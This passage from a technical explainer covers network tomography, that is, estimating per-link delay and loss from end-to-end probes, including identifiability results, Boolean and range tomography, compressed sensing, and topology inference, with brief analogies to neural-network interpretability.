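If the delays on the paths to B and C have variances of 9 and 20 and a covariance of 4, in squared milliseconds, the delay on the shared link has a variance of 4. That leaves a variance of 9 − 4 = 5 for B's branch and 20 − 4 = 16 for C's, so an engineer could conclude that C's branch has the most erratic queue.

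The average delays remain unknown. A change along (−1, 1, 1) leaves every probe's arrival times unchanged, so no statistic calculated from those times could detect it.

Multicast solves this problem for loss because a probe's arrival at C proves that it crossed the shared link. It doesn't solve the problem for delay, because a delay of 70 milliseconds at C doesn't show how that delay was divided between the shared link and C's branch. For queueing delay, however, a similar proof is possible. If a probe reaches C without waiting, the queue on the shared link must have been empty, so any wait that B recorded for the same probe happened on B's branch. If every queue is empty some of the time, the engineer can learn the average waits this way.

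Another way to determine the mean delays is to assume a relation between each link's mean and variance. If delays were exponentially distributed, the mean would equal the standard deviation, so the variances of 4, 5 and 16 would imply mean delays of 2, 2.2 and 4 milliseconds. These estimates would be only as reliable as the assumption that delays are exponential.

### When the whole distribution is identifiable

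An average and a variance give a limited picture of a delay that is usually near zero but occasionally very long. Chen, Cao and Bu (2007), in *Network Tomography: Identifiability and Fourier Domain Estimation*, proved that the engineer can recover much more than the variance. They assume that link delays are independent and have finite means. They also need a condition on each link's characteristic function, φ(t) = E[e^{itX}], which is another way of writing down the full distribution of the delay X. Either all the links' characteristic functions must be analytic, as those of normal and Poisson distributions are, or none may equal zero at any real t. Under these conditions:

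- On a multicast tree whose internal nodes all have at least two onward links, the joint distribution of the path delays determines the distribution of every link's delay, up to a shift.
- On a more general network, the same holds if a certain matrix has as much rank as there are links. Its rows are the rows of the routing matrix and the entry-by-entry products of every pair of those rows. The shifts have to leave every path's mean delay unchanged.

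"Up to a shift" means that the shape of the distribution is known but not its position. The engineer can learn how spread out and how lopsided a link's delays are, but not their average. In the second result, the product of two rows has a 1 for each link that both paths use. For the fork, the enlarged matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its rank is 3, whereas the routing matrix alone has rank 2. The extra row contributes the equation that gave the shared link's variance.

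The proof for the fork is short. When independent variables are added, their characteristic functions multiply, so the joint characteristic function of the two path delays is φ₁(t + s) φ₂(t) φ₃(s). Suppose another set of link distributions gives the same product, and let gⱼ be the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' functions for link j. Then, for t and s near zero,

$$g_1(t+s)+g_2(t)+g_3(s)=0$$

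Setting s to zero gives g₂ = −g₁, and setting t to zero gives g₃ = −g₁. Therefore g₁(t + s) = g₁(t) + g₁(s). The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through the origin. Such a line corresponds exactly to a shift, so the two sets of distributions can differ only by a constant moved between the shared link and the branches.

The argument works near t = 0, and the condition on the characteristic functions extends it to all values. Chen, Cao and Bu showed that this extension can fail without the condition by giving both branches a characteristic function that is zero for |t| above 1. The product is then zero unless t and s are both between −1 and 1, so the measurements contain no information about φ₁ beyond 2. Two distributions for the shared link whose characteristic functions differ only beyond 2 therefore produce the same distribution of path delays.

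The distributions in this exception include negative values, which delays cannot have. Chen, Cao and Bu left open whether real delays could ever be unidentifiable in this way. It seems they could not, because the characteristic function of a nonnegative quantity is determined everywhere by its values on any interval around zero. If so, sampling error and dependence between links, rather than the technical condition, limit how well the shapes of the delay distributions can be recovered in practice.

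### Estimating the distributions

Most methods divide delay into bins. They might, for instance, round each link's delay to a whole number of milliseconds and estimate the probability of each value. According to *Statistical inverse problems*, the two conditions on groups of receivers that make link loss identifiable are also necessary and sufficient for identifying these delay distributions. Because such models start at zero delay, they also fix the position of each distribution.

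Maximum-likelihood estimation is computationally difficult because it has to account for every combination of link delays that could add up to the observed totals. With n bins per link and J links, Chen, Cao and Bu put the computational complexity at around nᴶ. A tree with four receivers has seven links, and 12 bins on each would allow more than 35 million combinations. *Statistical inverse problems* describes a faster approach that fits small subtrees separately and then reconciles the results.

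It is also hard to choose one bin width for links that differ in speed. Chen, Cao and Bu give the example of one link whose delays range from 0 to 12 and another whose delays range from 0 to 240. Bins of width 1 give the slow link 240 bins, far more than it needs, but are still too coarse for the fast one. Ten bins of varying width per link, placed where delays are most common, described both links well.

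Their method allows this because it compares characteristic functions instead of the delays themselves. They model each link's delay as a mixture of a spike at zero, for an empty queue, several flat segments and an exponential tail. The unknowns are the weights of these pieces. The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the characteristic function of the measured path delays at a few thousand values of t.
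2. Choose starting weights for every link, which together predict a value at each of those points.
3. Adjust one link's weights to bring the predictions as close as possible to the measurements, while keeping the other links fixed.
4. Go on to the next link, and repeat until the weights stop changing.

With the other links fixed, the squared error is a quadratic function of one link's weights, so each adjustment is quick. The error never increases, but the procedure can get stuck at a local minimum. When Chen, Cao and Bu drew random values of t for all the receivers at once, most of the characteristic function's values were close to zero and contained little information. Drawing values of t for two receivers at a time gave better results.

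In a simulation with four receivers, 500 probes and delays that took six equally spaced values, the new method's median error was 50% higher than that of maximum likelihood. Weighting the points by their sampling errors reduced the gap to 22%. This setting suits maximum likelihood best. The new method is more useful for continuous delays on links of different speeds. In simulations with average delays that varied by a factor of 20, using 2,000 probes and bins of varying width gave estimates almost identical to the true distributions.

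Chen, Cao and Bu also simulated a tree with eight receivers using traffic recorded on real internet links. The average error in the estimated delays was about 6.5% of a link's standard deviation, and the only visible discrepancy was on the link with the smallest average delay. The traffic for different links came from recordings at different sites, so the simulation tests the method against realistic bursts over time more than against dependence between links.

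### Clocks that disagree

Any difference between the sender's clock and a receiver's becomes part of the measured delay. If C's clock is a constant 30 milliseconds fast, every delay to C looks 30 milliseconds longer. That changes the average but not the variances, the covariance or the shape of the distributions. Because a constant offset only shifts the delays, it doesn't affect the quantities that multicast can identify. Subtracting the smallest delay seen on each path removes the offset along with the fixed travel time.

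A drifting clock is more harmful. Suppose A's clock steadily loses 10 milliseconds during the experiment. Both path delays contain the same error, which adds about 8.3 to their covariance, since a quantity spread evenly over a range of 10 has a variance of 100/12. In the earlier example, the estimated variance of the shared link would rise from 4 to 12.3, and the estimates for the branches would stay the same. Drift in a receiver's clock would inflate the estimated variance of that receiver's own branch.

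### Doing without multicast

Many networks do not support multicast, and some have it switched off for security reasons. The usual substitute is to send ordinary packets to different receivers in quick succession, in the hope that they meet the same conditions on the shared link. *Statistical inverse problems* describes this as mimicking multicast.

The imitation is imperfect, since a queue may have room for one packet and not for the next. Let β be the probability that the second packet crosses the shared link if the first one did. The formula for the fork then gives α₁/β instead of α₁. If the two packets are always either both delivered or both lost on the shared link, β is 1 and the estimate is right. If their losses are independent, β equals α₁, and the formula always estimates zero loss on the shared link. With α₁ = 0.95 and β = 0.99, the estimated loss on the shared link is 4% instead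 of 5%, and the formula attributes the difference to the branches. Dependence between the branches causes an error in the opposite direction, so in practice the two errors may partly cancel and be hard to detect.

In *Network Loss Inference with Second Order Statistics of End-to-End Flows*, Nguyen and Thiran (2007) consider these packet clusters less accurate than multicast and costly to set up. Their alternative relies on congestion changing over time.

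*Generalized Network Tomography* (Thoppe, 2012) uses only the separate distribution of delays on each path, so it doesn't need simultaneous probes. It models every link's delay distribution as a weighted combination of the same known exponential distributions. The delay distribution of a path then gives a set of polynomial equations whose solutions include the weights of each link on that path. On the fork, the shared link's weights are among the solutions for both paths, while each branch's weights appear only in the solutions for its own path.

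This method identifies the links if no two of them appear on exactly the same paths, which is true of any multicast tree. This is consistent with the finding that separate probes are not enough, because the additional information comes from the model. No two links may have the same weights, and the exponential distributions must be known in advance. The model is not very restrictive, since combinations of exponentials can approximate any continuous delay distribution. However, Thoppe aimed to justify the method in theory and included simulations only as illustrations.

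### Using variances to find lossy links

The loss rate on a busy link varies over time, so the loss rates of two paths that share the link rise and fall together, even if no two of their packets travelled side by side. Nguyen and Thiran measure this by dividing time into short periods called snapshots. In each snapshot, a computer sends 1,000 ordinary probes along every path and records the fraction that arrives. They take logarithms of these fractions, so that each path's value is the sum of its links' values, and then calculate how the paths' values vary together over many snapshots.

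If the links vary independently, the covariance of two paths is the sum of the variances of the links they share. This gives linear equations in the link variances. Their matrix is the routing matrix enlarged with the products of its rows, which also appears in Chen, Cao and Bu's second result. Nguyen and Thiran proved that this matrix has full column rank if routes stay fixed during the experiment and no two paths meet, separate and meet again. Links that always appear together count as one.

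The result applies to networks with any number of senders and to links that behave differently in the two directions. Zhao, Chen and Bindel showed that, for such one-way links, average loss is generally not identifiable on any stretch shorter than a whole path. However, the variance of each link is identifiable. Together, the two results also imply that Chen, Cao and Bu's theorem covers all these networks, provided that probes on different paths have the same delays on the links they share.

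Knowing how much a link's loss varies is not the same as knowing the loss itself. To get from one to the other, Nguyen and Thiran assume that links with higher average loss also have more variable loss. They then:

1. estimate every link's variance from past snapshots;
2. remove the links with the lowest variances from the routing matrix, one at a time, until the remaining columns are independent;
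3. set the loss of the removed links to zero and solve for the rest using the latest snapshot.

The assumption has some empirical support. Over one day in April 2007, Nguyen and Thiran measured 17,200 paths on PlanetLab, a research network of computers around the world, and found that loss varied more on paths with higher average loss. But they measured whole paths, so the data do not directly show that the same is true of individual links.

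Simulations tested the method on four kinds of artificial network and two real internet maps. A tenth of the links were congested and lost between 5% and 20% of their packets, while the others lost at most 0.2%. From 50 snapshots, the method found between 87% and 96% of the congested links, and between 3% and 6% of the links it flagged were not congested. These detection rates are a safer guide to how well the method works than the reported errors in the loss rates, which were at most 0.26 percentage points. Errors that small are hard to reconcile with the missed links, because an estimate so close to a true loss of 5% or more could not fall below the threshold of 0.2%.

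Accuracy fell as the share of congested links rose from 5% to 25%. When too many links are congested, the method must remove some of them to get a matrix it can solve, and it wrongly assigns them zero loss. It then attributes those losses to other links when it solves the remaining equations.

On PlanetLab, 381 computers completed a 24-hour experiment. The true loss rates of the links were unknown, so Nguyen and Thiran estimated them from half of the paths and used the estimates to predict the loss on the other half. More than 95% of the predictions were within half a percentage point. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because many internet paths lose almost no packets, and a method that assigned zero loss to every link would also predict those paths correctly. The test also checks only the totals for whole paths, which can be right even when the estimates for individual links are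 wrong.

In the same data, 99% of the congested links stayed congested for only one five-minute snapshot. Such short episodes produce the variation the method needs. But they also mean the method can miss a link that becomes congested for the first time, because the link's past variance is low and the method may set its loss to zero.

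## Finding a few bad links with fewer measurements than links

Most links on a working network lose few packets and add little delay. An engineer who can assume that only a few of n links are bad does not need n independent measurements to find them. In the fork, for example, two paths are too few to determine three delays but enough to find one slow link. If packets to both receivers suddenly take 20 milliseconds longer, the shared link is the only single link that could be responsible. The measurements would be the same if both branches had slowed by 20 milliseconds at once, so the engineer has to assume that only one link slowed and could not tell from the data if that assumption were false.

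### Good paths and bad paths

Boolean tomography needs only a good-or-bad result for each path. A path is bad if at least one of its links is bad, and good otherwise. Duffield proposed this approach in 2003 as a more practical alternative to estimating every link's exact performance, according to *Range Tomography* (Zarifzadeh, Gowdagere and Dovrolis, 2012). Small loss rates take many probes to measure accurately. With 1,000 probes each, two paths through the same link with a 1% loss rate could easily show losses of 0.7% and 1.3%.

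Duffield's rule is to pick the smallest set of links that would explain all the bad paths without making any good path bad. Take a tree in which link 1 joins A to a router, link 2 joins that router to B, and link 3 joins it to a second router, from which links 4 and 5 lead to D and E. Suppose the paths to D and E are bad and the path to B is good. The good path clears links 1 and 2, which leaves five possible explanations:

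- link 3 alone;
- link 3 together with link 4, link 5 or both;
- links 4 and 5 without link 3.

The rule selects link 3. If each link independently has a 5% chance of being bad, link 3 is the only bad link 86% of the time, and links 4 and 5 are bad while link 3 is good 4.5% of the time. If the chance is 20%, those figures become 55% and 14%.

On a tree with one sender, the smallest set is easy to find by working down from the sender and stopping at each link below which every path is bad. On a general network, finding it is NP-hard, so programs usually approximate it by repeatedly picking the link that lies on the most unexplained bad paths.

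### When the smallest set is wrong

The smallest set is a good guess only if links are about equally likely to be bad. Suppose link 3 is well maintained and bad 0.1% of the time, while links 4 and 5 are overloaded and each bad 10% of the time. If the paths to D and E are both bad, links 4 and 5 both being bad is about 12 times as probable as link 3 alone being bad, but the rule still selects link 3.

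One bad link can also hide another. If link 3 is bad, the paths to D and E are bad whether or not links 4 and 5 work, so the smallest set leaves out links 4 and 5 even if they are also bad. Ma, He and colleagues (2015) point out in *Network Capability in Localizing Node Failures via End-to-end Path Measurements* that the rule guarantees neither that everything in the smallest set has failed nor that everything outside it works.

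The size of the loss or delay can sometimes reveal a hidden fault. Xu, Mallada and Tang (2010), in *Compressive Sensing over Graphs*, give an example with six links and four paths:

| Links on the path | Extra delay |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | 5 |
| 3, 4 | 0 |
| 2, 5 | 3 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0 |

The two paths without extra delay show that links 3, 4, 5 and 6 are good. Link 2 lies on both bad paths, so Duffield's rule selects it alone. But link 2 alone would add the same delay to both paths, and their delays differ. Since link 5 is good, link 2 must add a delay of 3, and link 1 must add the remaining delay of 2.

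### How many simultaneous faults are identifiable

Before relying on the smallest set, an engineer would like to know how many faults the paths can distinguish. A network is k-identifiable if any two different sets of at most k faults give different path outcomes, which means that at least one path crosses one set and misses the other. The largest such k is the network's maximal identifiability. Most of the theory concerns faulty nodes, but it also covers links if you treat each link as an extra node between its two ends.

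In the tree above, each single fault gives a different pattern of bad paths. But a fault on link 3 alone gives the same pattern as faults on both links 3 and 4, so the maximal identifiability is 1. Galesi and Ranjbar (2017) prove in *Tight bounds for maximal identifiability of failure nodes in Boolean network tomography* that it is also 1 for every tree with a monitor at the root and at each end, provided every router branches.

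Hidden faults limit other networks too. Suppose every measurement path through node v also crosses at least one node in a set F that doesn't include v. If every node in F fails, the outcomes are the same whether or not v has failed. Ma and colleagues show that this is almost the only obstacle to identifying failures. If the smallest set that can hide a node has h members, the maximal identifiability is either h − 1 or h.

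The maximal identifiability therefore can't exceed the smallest number of neighbours that any node has, since no probe can test a node when all its neighbours have failed. This assumes, as Galesi and Ranjbar do, that no probe visits only a single node. Adding monitors does not raise this limit, but adding links can. In a d-dimensional grid with two-way links, 2d monitors are enough for a maximal identifiability of at least d − 1.

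With m paths, even a single fault is identifiable among at most 2ᵐ − 1 nodes, because each node needs its own pattern of bad paths. Eight paths could therefore cover up to 255 nodes. Bartolini, He and Khamfroush show in *Fundamental Limits of Failure Identifiability by Boolean Network Tomography* that the limit is much lower for real routes. Under most routing systems, two paths that share two nodes also share everything between them. Each of the other seven paths can then join a given path only once and leave it only once, so the nodes along that path can have at most 14 different patterns. This reduces the limit for eight paths from 255 nodes to 52.

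If no path has more than eight nodes, the limit falls to 36. Eight such paths have at most 64 places for nodes in total. The arrangement that uses the fewest places puts 8 nodes on one path each and 28 on two paths each, which takes 8 + 56 = 64 places. Bartolini and colleagues give a network that reaches this limit.

Control over routes can greatly improve an engineer's ability to identify failures, even in a small network. Ma and colleagues describe a network with three monitors and four other nodes. With three fixed routes, the engineer can identify the states of three of those four nodes if at most one fails, but of only two if more can fail. If the engineer can choose any route between two monitors that visits no node twice, they can identify all four states when up to three nodes fail. If probes can also return to the monitor that sent them, the engineer can identify all four states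 however many nodes fail.

### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the general theory of recovering a long list of numbers from a few sums when most of the numbers are zero or close to it. Finding k large values among n takes on the order of k log(n/k) well-chosen sums. Xu and colleagues compare this with yes-or-no tests, which take on the order of k² log(n/k). For 1,000 links of which 5 are bad, k log(n/k) is about 26, and the actual number of measurements is some multiple of that. The number stays small because each measurement can rule out a large share of the roughly 8 trillion ways to choose 5 links from 1,000.

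The null space again determines whether the answer is unique. If two solutions each have at most k nonzero values, their difference is a null-space vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. So when at most k links are bad, they are always identifiable if and only if every nonzero null-space vector has more than 2k nonzero entries. In the fork, the null-space vector (−1, 1, 1) has three nonzero entries, so one bad link is identifiable but two are not.

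The values of the good links have to be close to zero. Total delays don't meet this condition, because every link takes some time to cross. An engineer can instead subtract each path's normal delay from its measured delay and look for the few links that have slowed down. Likewise, a search for the few attention heads that matter in a model assumes the other heads have effects close to zero.

### Recovering the values

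Trying every set of bad links would take too long on a large network. L1 minimisation avoids this by choosing, among all the solutions that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In the fork with 20 extra milliseconds on both paths, the solutions have the form (20 − t, t, t). For t between 0 and 20 their sum is 20 + t, so the minimum is at t = 0, with all the extra delay on the shared link.

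L1 minimisation recovers every set of k bad links if and only if, in every nonzero null-space vector, the k largest entries by absolute value have a smaller total absolute value than the rest. The fork meets this condition for one bad link, because the largest entry has absolute value 1 and the rest total 2. If two links always appear together, the null space contains a vector with entries 1 and −1 for those links and 0 elsewhere, so the condition fails because the two entries have equal absolute value.

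With measurement errors, it makes little sense to fit the totals exactly. The lasso instead minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_{\text{paths}}(\text{measured total}-\text{predicted total})^2+\lambda\sum_{\text{links}}|x_j|$$

A larger λ gives fewer nonzero links and a looser fit. If the extra delays in the fork are 21 and 19 milliseconds, an exact fit with the smallest sum puts 19 on the shared link and 2 on B's branch. With λ = 4, the lasso puts 18 on the shared link and zero on the others. It correctly treats the difference between the paths as noise, but it shrinks the estimate below 20, the average of the two measurements. A common remedy is to keep the links the lasso selects and estimate their values again without the penalty.

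Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy alternative:

1. Give each link a score by adding up the unexplained amounts on its paths and dividing the size of that sum by the square root of the number of paths.
2. Add the link with the highest score to the list of bad links.
3. Fit the values of all the links on the list together by least squares, and subtract the fitted totals from the measurements.
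4. Repeat until the remainder is no larger than the measurement error.

For measurements of 21 and 19 milliseconds, the shared link scores 28.3 and the branches score 21 and 19. The procedure picks the shared link, estimates its extra delay as 20 milliseconds, and stops if an error of 1 millisecond is acceptable. It is fast, but it never removes a link it has picked, so an early mistake stays in the answer.

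Both methods work reliably when the measurement matrix has the restricted isometry property, meaning it roughly preserves the length of every vector with few nonzero entries. A matrix of random numbers very probably has this property once it has on the order of k log(n/k) rows.

### Why routes are worse than random measurements

Each row of a routing matrix has to describe a connected route, and its entries count how often that path crosses each link, so an engineer can't fill the matrix with random numbers. A measurement that includes two links that do not touch must also include links between them. Neighbouring links tend to lie on nearly the same paths, which makes their columns hard to tell apart.

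Some ambiguities remain no matter how many routes the engineer adds. On a network with one-way links, for example, a delay on every link into an ordinary router produces the same path totals as an equal delay on every link out of it. So if such a router has three neighbours, no set of paths can guarantee that the engineer will identify three bad links, even on a network with thousands of links.

Firooz and Roy (2010), in *Network Tomography via Compressed Sensing*, gave conditions under which a routing matrix is good enough, based on expansion, a property that suits matrices of zeros and ones. If each link lies on d paths, every group of up to 2k links must together lie on at least (1 − ε)d different paths per link in the group. Links that share most of their paths violate this condition. Earlier work had required ε to be below 1/6.

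Firooz and Roy's *Link Delay Estimation via Expander Graphs* (2011) tested how often networks meet this condition. It generated internet-like networks with 12 to 30 endpoints and measured the shortest path between each pair. Between 30% and 40% of the networks met the original condition for one bad link, and at most 24% met it for three. Relaxing the limit on ε to 1/4 raised the shares to 70–74% for one bad link and 46–56% for three. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so networks that fail it may still allow recovery.

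But the relaxed condition gives a weak guarantee. For one bad link, the total error can be up to six times the combined delay of all the good links. If 100 good links each add 0.2 milliseconds, the guarantee allows an error of up to 120 milliseconds, though the congested links in the simulations had delays of only 10 milliseconds. For several bad links, the guarantee limits only the average error over different sets of bad links.

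Xu and colleagues reached a more optimistic result by sending probes on random walks. They proved that on a sufficiently well-connected network with n nodes, on the order of k log n walks are enough for L1 minimisation to recover k bad links. *Graph-Constrained Group Testing* (2010) had used similar walks for yes-or-no tests. Firooz and Roy object that most networks are not sufficiently connected and that their routes are usually fixed. The walks would also be too long for many real networks, because their length grows in proportion to the number of links, and an internet packet's time-to-live limits it to at most 255 hops.

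Requiring each test to be connected may not by itself make tests much less effective. In most of the simulations in *Unconstraining graph-constrained group testing* (2018), tests on random connected pieces of a network did nearly as well as tests on arbitrary sets of links, and they often did much better than random walks. But an ordinary probe follows one route, so it can cover a branching piece of a network only if it can double back.

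### Boolean, analog and range tomography

Zarifzadeh and colleagues propose a compromise between Boolean tomography and methods that estimate a value for each link, which they call "analog tomography". In their example, three paths that share a link lose 15%, 5% and 7% of their packets. Boolean tomography selects only the shared link as bad. But a single bad link should cause similar losses on all three paths, so it can't fully explain these losses unless the measurements are very noisy.

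Range tomography allows for noise by treating two loss rates as similar if the larger is at most 1 + α times the smaller. With α = 0.5, the paths that lose 5% and 7% are similar, but the path that loses 15% is not. The algorithm starts with the lowest loss rate, finds the link that most of the similar paths share, and averages their loss rates, which gives 6% here. It then divides and multiplies this average by 1.5 to give the link a range of 4% to 9%. Subtracting 6% from the remaining path's 15% leaves 9%, so the algorithm assigns a range of 6% to 13.5% to another link on that path.

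The researchers compared three methods in simulations on two US research networks, Internet2 and ESnet, and on a PlanetLab map with 4,672 links. The analog method was L1 minimisation with no negative values allowed.

| Method | Estimate for a bad link | Bad links it missed | Good links it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean | None | Most of the three; it found up to 13% fewer than range tomography | Few |
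| L1 minimisation | One loss rate | Few | Many; it flagged 30% more links than range tomography on ESnet and 40% more on PlanetLab |
| Range | A range of loss rates | Few | Few |

L1 minimisation flagged too many links because it used extra links to explain differences caused by noise. When losses came in bursts, the accuracy of its estimates fell by about 25%. Over 93% of the ranges from range tomography contained the true loss rate, partly because the ranges were wide. With α = 0.5, a central estimate of 4% has a range of 2.7% to 6%.

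Zarifzadeh and colleagues also applied range tomography to 749 congestion events on the real networks. More than 97% of the congested paths appeared to have just one congested link. This supports the rarity assumption less than it seems to, because the algorithm looks for as few bad links as possible. To check the results, they estimated the ranges from some of the paths, compared them with the rest, and found no inconsistencies. But α was 2 on Internet2 and ESnet, so each range ran from a third of the central estimate to three times that estimate, which is wide enough that even fairly poor estimates could have passed.

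### Signs that the bad links are not rare

Faults can occur together for reasons the network map does not show. Ma and colleagues give the example of data-centre routers that share a power supply or cooling unit. They also say that multiple failures are more common than one might think.

A low share of good paths is an early sign that the bad links will be hard to identify, because the engineer can clear fewer links and more sets of bad links fit the data. If each link is bad with probability p, independently of the others, a path with L links is good with probability (1 − p)ᴸ. The PlanetLab paths had about 15 links on average. With 15 links, 86% of paths are good if 1% of links are bad, 46% if 5% are bad, and 21% if 10% are bad.

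The number of bad links in an answer is another clue to whether it is correct. If a network is 2-identifiable and the smallest consistent set has four links, other sets of four may fit equally well. L1 minimisation always has a solution with no more nonzero links than measurements, even when the true values are not sparse. An answer with 48 bad links from 50 paths therefore suggests that the method has fitted the data without identifying the links that are actually bad.

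If no set of k links can explain the measurements to within their expected error, either more than k links are bad or something else is wrong. If every link on a bad path also lies on a good path, this suggests an error in the map or the measurements, because assuming more bad links could not explain the result. Repeating the probes can show whether the fault was temporary. If a path stays bad after a repair, it may have another fault that went undetected because of the repaired link.

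Checking predictions on new paths is more informative, but only if their rows are not combinations of the rows already measured. Otherwise, every solution makes the same prediction. In the fork, a probe from B to C would test the assumption. It will take as long as before if only the shared link has slowed, but 40 milliseconds longer if both branches have slowed by 20 milliseconds each.

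## Working with unknown, split and changing routes

All the methods described so far need a correct routing matrix. On the open internet, an engineer may have no reliable map, and packets between the same two computers may take several routes. Routes also change, often because of the fault the engineer is trying to find.

### Inferring a tree from its receivers

When the routes from one sender form a tree, the probes themselves can reveal its shape. The longer two receivers' paths stay together, the more losses they share. Duffield, Horowitz and colleagues (2002), in *Multicast Topology Inference From Measured End-to-End Loss*, rebuild the tree from the receivers up:

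1. Estimate the loss on the shared part of the path for every pair of receivers.
2. Join the pair with the most shared loss at a new router.
3. Treat that pair as a single receiver, which gets a probe if either member does.
4. Repeat until only one receiver is left.

The pair with the most shared loss must branch from the same router. Otherwise, one of the two would share a longer stretch, and therefore more loss, with a closer neighbour.

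Take the earlier tree with receivers B, D and E, and suppose the engineer has the logs of 10,000 multicast probes but no map. B received 8,550 probes, D 6,840 and E 3,800. The formula for the fork gives the pass rate of each pair's shared stretch:

| Pair | Probes that reached both | Pass rate of the shared part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B and D | 6,156 | 0.855 × 0.684 / 0.6156 = 0.95 |
| B and E | 3,420 | 0.855 × 0.38 / 0.342 = 0.95 |
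| D and E | 3,420 | 0.684 × 0.38 / 0.342 = 0.76 |

D and E share a loss of 24%, and the other pairs share only 5%, so D and E join first. (The raw counts would not have shown this, because E has as many probes in common with B as with D.) Only B and the combined receiver are left, and they join at a router nearer the sender. This gives the original tree, with the same pass rates as before.

The same procedure works for delay, except that the pair whose path delays have the largest covariance joins first.

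*Network Tomography Based on Additive Metrics* connects this problem to evolutionary biology, where researchers reconstruct the family tree of living species without seeing their extinct ancestors. It defines the distance between two receivers as

$$d(i,j)=\log\frac{P(i)\,P(j)}{P(i\text{ and }j)^2}$$

which equals the sum of −log(pass rate) over the links between them. By a theorem of Buneman, the distances between all the endpoints, including the sender, determine both the tree and the length of every link. But the two closest receivers do not always branch from the same router. In the example, B and D are 0.43 apart while D and E are 0.80 apart, because E's own link loses half its packets. The engineer avoids this mistake by comparing how far each pair's paths run together from the sender, which is half of d(A,i) + d(A,j) − d(i,j). Biologists have no data from the common ancestor, whereas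 the engineer controls the sender.

The method cannot detect some parts of the network. If a router has only one onward link, the links on either side of it appear as one. The method also misses a link that loses no packets. If the link between the two routers lost none, all three pairs would have a shared pass rate of 0.95, as they would if B, D and E branched from a single router. The method also does not identify routers by address, so an engineer can learn that D and E share a router without learning which one.

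Measured values are never exactly equal, so the engineer has to decide which differences are too small to count. Duffield and colleagues first build a tree in which every router has two branches, then remove the internal links whose estimated loss is below a threshold. A threshold that is too low keeps links that exist only because of sampling error, and one that is too high removes real links. In simulations, a few thousand probes were enough to recover trees whose links lost only about 1% of packets. An exhaustive search for the most probable tree was no more accurate overall and takes far more computation, since ten receivers already allow more than 34 million trees with two branches at every router.

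### Routes that split

The procedure assumes that the network has one path from the sender to each receiver. Many networks instead use load balancers, which spread traffic over parallel links. Suppose a load balancer sends half the packets over a link with a delay of 10 milliseconds and half over one with a delay of 30. The average delay is

$$\tfrac12\times 10+\tfrac12\times 30=20$$

but delays of 20 and 20, or 5 and 35, give the same average. The row of the routing matrix now contains halves instead of ones, and the null space includes the change that adds a millisecond to one link and subtracts it from the other. If the engineer doesn't know how the traffic divides, even more solutions fit. For example, three quarters of the packets could take 15 milliseconds and the rest 35.

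Individual timings contain more information than the average. If they form two equal clusters around 10 and 30 milliseconds, the engineer can infer both delays and the even split, provided that each link's delay varies by much less than the 20-millisecond gap. The engineer still cannot tell from the clusters which physical link is slower.

Load balancers usually choose a route based on fields in the packet's header, so an engineer can keep probes on one route by keeping those fields fixed. A version of traceroute called Paris traceroute does this. But the probes then test only that route. They might all take the 10-millisecond link while half of the users' packets take the other.

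Splitting causes a different problem for loss. If traffic is split evenly between two links, one delivering every packet and the other delivering half, the pass rate is 0.75. Putting halves in the routing matrix and taking logarithms would predict 0.71, because the average of two logarithms is not the logarithm of the average. Boolean tomography can also miss a bad link when traffic is split. If one of 16 parallel links drops 10% of its packets, the path loses only about 0.6%, so an engineer who counts any path with less than 1% loss as good would wrongly classify all 16 links as good.

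Averages can hide the same kind of mixture in a neural network. A component with a moderate average effect over many prompts may have a large effect on half of them and none on the rest.

### Routes that move

Suppose traffic from A to B normally takes a main link with a delay of 10 milliseconds, and a backup link takes 25. When the main link breaks, the routers switch to the backup and probes take 15 milliseconds longer. An engineer who still uses the old routing matrix will attribute the extra delay to the main link, which no longer carries any packets. If the engineer measures loss instead and the backup drops no packets, Boolean tomography will treat the path as good and therefore classify the broken link as good too. If the extra traffic overloads the backup, an engineer using the old matrix will attribute the resulting losses to the wrong link. Ablating a component of a neural network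 can cause a similar error if other components compensate for it.

Measurements that span a route change mix the old and new routes. Ghita, Argyraki and Thiran (2010), in *Network Tomography on Correlated Links*, therefore discard any snapshot in which a path changes and end the experiment there. This keeps the equations valid, but if a failure changes the route, the measurements from the moment of that failure are lost.

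In the slides *Network Tomography for Fault Diagnosis*, Teixeira, Cunha and colleagues report that applying tomography directly to raw measurements produced an alarm every minute on PlanetLab and every two minutes on a private network run by the company Thomson. They call these false alarms and explain that some losses were very brief, the network's layout could change, and different monitors measured different conditions. A set of good and bad paths collected at different moments may not describe any single state of the network. They proposed checking that a path's failure was persistent before using tomography to locate the fault.

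### Links with hidden equipment in common

Even a map with the correct routes can be misleading, because traceroute does not reveal equipment below the level of routers. Two links that look separate on the map may run through the same switch or cable and become congested together.

In the fork, this makes the shared link's congestion impossible to identify, because the engineer can no longer calculate how often both branches would be congested at once.

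Another sender can help. Suppose it connects to the router by its own link and sends probes to C. Congestion on the shared link alone still affects only the two original paths, while congestion on both branches affects all three. Ghita and colleagues prove that every link's probability of congestion is identifiable if two conditions hold: the engineer knows which groups of links may be correlated, and no two sets of links, each drawn from within a single group, lie on exactly the same paths. The engineer does not need to know how strong the correlations are.

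In simulations with 10% of links congested and strong correlations between links, a practical version of the method estimated the congestion probability to within 0.1 for 95% of the potentially congested links. A method that assumed links were independent did so for 50%, or 80% when correlations were weak. The practical version also did better than that method when half of the congested links had correlations it did not account for.

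However, allowing for more correlations is not always safer. If any link might be correlated with any other, the engineer has to merge links until each path is a single link, and tomography then adds nothing to the path measurements.

### Tests on the internet

A large European internet provider wanted to know when the networks it exchanges traffic with were causing problems for its customers. Ghita, Karakus and colleagues (2011), in *Shifting Network Tomography Toward A Practical Goal*, tested three algorithms for identifying which links are congested during a period of a few minutes. The first favours links that lie on many bad paths. The second learns how often each link is congested and assumes that links become congested independently, while the third allows for correlations between links.

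On an artificial map with many crossing paths and congestion at random places, all three found about 90% of the congested links or more. Each did worse when its assumptions failed:

- With congestion concentrated at the edge of the network, the first algorithm found only 75% of the congested links.
- With correlated links, the second found less than 80%, and a quarter of the links it flagged were good.
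- When the links' congestion probabilities changed over time, the third found less than 80%.

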